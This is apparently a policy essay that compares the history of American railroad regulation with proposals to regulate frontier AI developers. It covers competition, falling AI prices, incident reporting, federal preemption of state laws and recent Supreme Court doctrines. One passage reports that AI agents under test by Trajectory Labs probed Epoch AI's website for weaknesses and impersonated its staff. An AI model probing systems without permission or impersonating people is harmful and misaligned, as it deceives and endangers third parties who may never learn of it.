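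Spending on this scale keeps the number of competitors small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The House draft bill of June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind), according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

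The railroads were funded differently from AI developers. White told Thompson that the men who ran the Pacific railroads avoided using their own money and relied on federal loans and land, and on bonds sold in Europe, where a $100 bond might bring in only $75 or $80. Thompson noted in November 2025 that rich private companies had paid for most AI construction out of their own cash, though borrowing was rising fast. Washington had a reason to open the Union Pacific's books in 1873 because it was a creditor of the company, but it has no comparable claim on most AI developers.

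A railroad that owned the only line into a town could rely on it for decades, whereas AI chips go out of date in a few years, so a developer that stops spending soon falls behind. Any one company's position is therefore less secure, though the industry is as expensive to enter as the railroads were.

### Are AI customers captive?

The merchants of Gilman paid what their railroad charged because they had no other way to ship, but most businesses that dislike one AI developer's price can send the same work to another.

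The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Across the benchmarks, the price fell an average of 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell.

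Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones that fit on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a developer stopped improving its models, customers could soon run equivalent ones themselves, paying only for electricity.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this threat to the big developers is smaller than it looks. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the developers are themselves cutting the cost of older levels of performance, so a customer may have no reason to leave. If so, the market could stay concentrated while prices fall.

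Falling prices also do not benefit all customers equally. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has often stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and do more reasoning. A customer who always needs the best model may save nothing. Railroad rates fell for much of the late nineteenth century, yet shippers in Gilman still paid more than shippers in Peoria. The average price is a poor guide to whether a particular customer has a choice. It would be more useful to know whether similar customers pay similar prices, but this is hard to check when large buyers negotiate privately.

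Customers may become more dependent on AI developers through applications. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) reports signs that models are becoming interchangeable and predicts that developers will look for profit in applications. Once a company has built its daily work around one developer's assistant, switching is expensive. But for now most AI customers are in a better position than Gilman's merchants, so the comparison with railroads is weak on this point.

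### What the government cannot see

Regulators had to learn what railroads did from the railroads themselves. Congress gave the ICC access to the companies' books in 1906, and in 1912 the Supreme Court upheld the ICC's orders requiring uniform accounts and detailed reports. Caputo treats the 1912 case as one of the foundations of modern administrative law.

The government knows at least as little about AI developers as it did about the railroads, and it would learn less from the developers' records. This is because developers often do not know everything their models can do, whereas a railroad knew what it charged. According to Lindsey, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with adversarial experts before release and still missed many abilities that emerged later.

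Caputo suggests that AI could also narrow the gap by translating technical records for judges, legislators and the public. By spring 2026 federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI. AI could help a regulator that has only three people to read ten thousand pages, but only if the company has to hand over the pages.

Voluntary disclosure has a poor record in cybersecurity. Many companies joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) explains that companies fear punishment or embarrassment if they reveal a weakness.

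CSIS prefers American aviation's system for reporting incidents. Airlines and manufacturers send reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organisation, which circulates them without names, and safety has improved significantly. The method may suit AI less well, because removing the name hides very little if only four or five developers could have had a particular accident. This is a reason to make reporting compulsory, with some protection for companies that report promptly. California already requires reports of serious incidents, but no federal law does.

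### State laws and a national business

Frontier AI developers sell in all fifty states, so state legislators again face the problem they had with the railroads, that each state is regulating companies that also operate in other states. Brookings counted about 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators by February 2026.

States that regulate AI developers are in a stronger position than Illinois was with the railroads. A maximum freight rate in Illinois did not help a farmer in Iowa. If California makes a developer publish a safety framework, people in Iowa can read it too, and the same precautions protect them because the company trains one model for everyone. Developers can fairly object that this lets California legislators set policy for people who did not elect them.

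Congress could preempt state AI laws. When the Supreme Court struck down state regulation of interstate railroad rates in the Wabash case, the Interstate Commerce Act became law just over three months later. But the commission it created turned out to have no power to set future rates, so interstate shippers went almost twenty years without a working replacement for the state rules. Anyone judging a preemption bill should therefore look at when the federal duty would become enforceable and whether it would survive in court.

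The June draft of the House bill would block state laws for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If the block began at once but the federal duties did not apply until detailed regulations were written, neither the blocked state laws nor the federal duties would be in force in the meantime.

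According to Caputo, the Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. An AI rule that took as long would arrive just as a three-year ban on state AI laws ran out.

In the meantime, developers would still be subject to European law and to general state laws on fraud and nuisance, which California is using against OpenAI. An attorney general is a much better plaintiff than a Gilman merchant suing over a few dollars. The main loss would be information, because a ban could suspend SB 53's reporting rules. Congress could avoid the problem by starting preemption on the day the federal duty becomes enforceable and letting state laws revive if a court blocks that duty.

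### How a new regulator would fare in court

From 1984 until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose Congress required developers to keep dangerous tests "adequately isolated", and a new regulator interpreted this as banning any live internet connection. A developer sues, arguing that a closely monitored connection is adequate. Before 2024 the regulator would probably have won if its reading was sensible. Now the judge would choose the best reading and might agree with the developer.

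*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, which is a different problem from the one that crippled the ICC in the 1890s. Judges then reopened the facts and let railroads bring evidence that the commission had never seen. *Loper Bright* left in place the rule that judges give considerable weight to an agency's factual findings, which grew out of the railroad decisions of 1907 to 1912. A new AI regulator would thus start in a better position on facts than the early ICC, but it would be weaker wherever Congress left the wording of a statute vague.

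The modern "major questions" doctrine is much closer to the Supreme Court's reasoning in 1897. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic or political significance. The Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from higher-emission plants. In 1897, Justice Brewer demanded clear words from Congress for much the same reason when he denied the ICC power over rates. An order that kept a leading AI model off the market could easily count as a major question.

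In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks fines, so the SEC cannot impose those fines in its own hearings. If judges extend this ruling to AI, a regulator would have to sue to collect fines, but it could still be effective. After 1906 the government also had to sue for the fines that backed ICC orders, and railroads obeyed because the orders themselves took effect without a lawsuit.

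In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The 1887 act had given ICC commissioners some protection against dismissal. The decision matters a good deal for an independent AI commission, but less for the three bills that were before Congress in early December, because they would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, where the president is already in charge.

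Caputo thinks the Supreme Court wants government that judges and voters can follow and limits what they can't follow, rather than simply being hostile to agencies. In 2025 the justices told lower courts to defer to agencies on the scope of environmental studies and upheld a broad grant of power to the Federal Communications Commission. Caputo's explanation fits these cases, although Caputo allows that partisanship may play a role.

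Whatever the justices' motives, Congress can reduce the risk by writing down the powers it means to give. Wording like the SAFE AI Act draft's "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" would help because it names something that officials may require. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still authorize an agency to define a term.

### Could the companies leave?

The Illinois Central could not move its track to Indiana, but a trained AI model is a file, which a company can copy to another country in hours. However, the data centres that train and run the models are fixed in place, and so are the customers. The EU can regulate American developers because they want to sell there.

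A foreign rival could still gain if American rules were very strict. This argument is more serious for AI than it was for railroads, since no British railroad could have taken over freight from Peoria. The best historical case for this worry is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The rules suited steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but they also applied to the light motor cars that inventors built in the 1880s. Parliament didn't repeal the flag requirement and raise the speed limit until 1896.

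Commentators have long blamed the act for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars. Lindsey repeats this claim but admits in a footnote that the article offers no proof. Railway companies and the operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for the restrictions. The act was therefore partly the result of legislators' fear and partly the result of older businesses using a safety law against a competitor, which is also how the ICC's rules on trucks came about.

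For AI, computing power limits how quickly a rival could take the lead. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that a moderate American safety rule would not immediately give China the lead.

Like frontier AI developers, the railroads mattered to national security. White told Thompson that the government first financed the Pacific railroads to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. Washington also ran the whole railroad system during the First World War. In both industries, the government has needed the companies it was supposed to restrain. The main difference is secrecy, since the national security agencies keep their tests of AI models classified.

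### Victims who may not know

In October 2026, AI agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published a report on the three incidents and found that the agents had reached no private data. Epoch studies AI, but a dentist's office or a small charity could be probed and impersonated in the same way and never learn what had happened.

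AI victims are harder to count than injured railroad workers were, and they have less in common. An injured brakeman knew who had hurt him, and after 1888 the ICC counted the casualties. AI victims also have no equivalent of the Troy Board of Trade or the railroad brotherhoods. Some can identify themselves and sue, as Adam Raine's parents did, but most of the people whom a large cyberattack would harm have no reason to organise because it hasn't happened yet. The nearest precedent is railroad finance, where outside investors could not see what insiders were doing and a binding rule took 53 years.

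Frontier AI could also cause a different kind of harm. Railroads overcharged and killed people steadily, so the country could survive the losses, count them and eventually pass a law. Even the rapid responses to the *Henry Clay* and Armagh disasters came after the deaths. Waiting for a disaster before acting is tolerable only if society can recover from the first one. It might not recover from the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, and some steps towards them cannot be undone. For example, a company that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

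No AI accident so far has come close to this. The case for treating AI differently depends on forecasts, and the red flag law is an example of how badly rules based on fear of a new machine can age. But if the forecasts are even partly right, this is the biggest difference between the two industries, because waiting for the first well-documented harm would be the wrong policy.

### What a lag costs

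Between 1850 and 1890 the American railroad network grew from 9,000 miles to 166,000, according to Census Bureau figures that Caputo cites. It grew about 18-fold in forty years, or slightly more than fourfold every twenty. A reasonable equivalent for AI is the total capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, AI grew about as much in one year as the railroads did in twenty.

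Prices show more practically what happens while a legislature waits. Suppose a criminal could use AI today to carry out a complicated cyberattack, but the computing would cost $1 million. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the average Roodman and Bye found, the cost of the attack would fall as follows.

| Length of delay | Where the figure comes from | Price of the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | From the Wabash decision until the federal act became law | about $527,000 |
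| 18 months | Before most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect | about $21,000 |
| 3 years | Changing the limit on fine particles | about $455 |

At $1 million, only governments and rich gangs could afford the attack. After three years a teenager could.

The numbers in the table are rough. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice, and carrying out a cyberattack differs from answering benchmark questions. The price of a given level of performance falls by about 66 percent a quarter when AI first reaches it, and by about 32 percent a quarter two years later. If prices follow that pattern, the table understates how much the first months of delay matter and may overstate the third year. Defenders get cheaper AI too, so the risk would not rise as quickly as the price falls.

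After a long delay, an AI rule can be out of date when it arrives, a problem the railroads' regulators hardly faced. The maximum rates that Congress allowed in 1906 applied to much the same kind of freight business it had tried to regulate in 1887. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a projection that training a model at the bill's computing threshold would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that performed about as well as leading models of a few months earlier, used roughly 3 percent of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

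This is a reason to let a regulator adjust the numbers, as the ICC did when it raised the required share of cars with power brakes to 85 percent. *Loper Bright* makes it important for Congress to grant that power explicitly.

### Would railroad-style rules do harm?

Wilson draws three lessons from the ICC. A duty not to discriminate sounds simple but is very hard to apply. A regulator needs a clear account of the problem, the solution and the limits of its own power. And well-meant rules can cost consumers a lot.

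Wilson cites a 1906 federal law that made it a crime for a railroad to carry goods it had produced or had an interest in, except timber, whose lobbyists obtained an exemption. The sponsors wanted to protect independent coal mines from railroads that owned mines. Wilson thinks it fortunate that the Supreme Court soon read the ban so narrowly that in practice it applied only to coal.

Antimonopoly scholars see similar conflicts of interest in AI. A developer that sells a model to a software company may also sell an application that competes with that company's product. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider separating such businesses, among other remedies. Brookings proposes a milder approach, starting with equal access to computing power and models, followed by oversight from an independent expert agency. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though the proposal does not obviously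 serve them. Brookings bases the idea on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to open the telephone business to competitors. It concedes that the industry consolidated anyway, and that AT&T, once broken up by an antitrust case, has largely reassembled itself.

Wilson's warning is a strong argument against price and access rules for AI at present. Most of the damage she describes dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when trucks and barges competed with the railroads and the ICC prevented price cuts. AI has falling prices and open-weight rivals, so it resembles the railroads' market in those decades more than Gilman in 1886. If businesses became locked in to one developer, the case for access rules would be stronger.

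Wilson's evidence has much less to do with safety. She discusses rates, mergers and market entry, but not couplers or brakes. When Congress deregulated most railroad rates in 1980, it kept the safety equipment laws. A reader could accept all her claims about grain rates and still want developers to isolate dangerous tests.

### Can one industry predict another?

This argument rests on a single case, and a biased one, because people remember the railroads for how slowly the law responded to them.

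Adding industries helps a little. Congress took 33 years and three statutes to get from its first steamboat law to a central inspection service. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required honest labels but did not require a drug to work, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not forbid false claims about cures. The first steamboat law and the 1906 act both started out weak, like the Interstate Commerce Act. But Lindsey chose these examples to criticise SB 1047, so they are not a random sample either. They are also not independent, since they all involved the same Congress and courts in a period when Americans were suspicious of federal power.

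Although the railroads are only one case, they show that a country can lose its state rules before its federal rules work, and that courts can make a vaguely worded statute ineffective. Whether either could happen again depends on conditions that anyone can check now, such as the text of a preemption clause. The length of the lag is harder to carry over to AI, because it depended on circumstances such as who sat in the Senate in 1905.

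Lindsey's history also contains an exception to the usual delay. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress ordered continuous federal inspection in 1906, the year the book came out. The largest packers opposed inspection at first, but came to support it because the public no longer trusted their meat and taxpayers would cover the cost. AI developers are under no such commercial pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI was earning about $6.5 million in revenue per employee and Anthropic about $14 million, more than any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms, according to Epoch AI.
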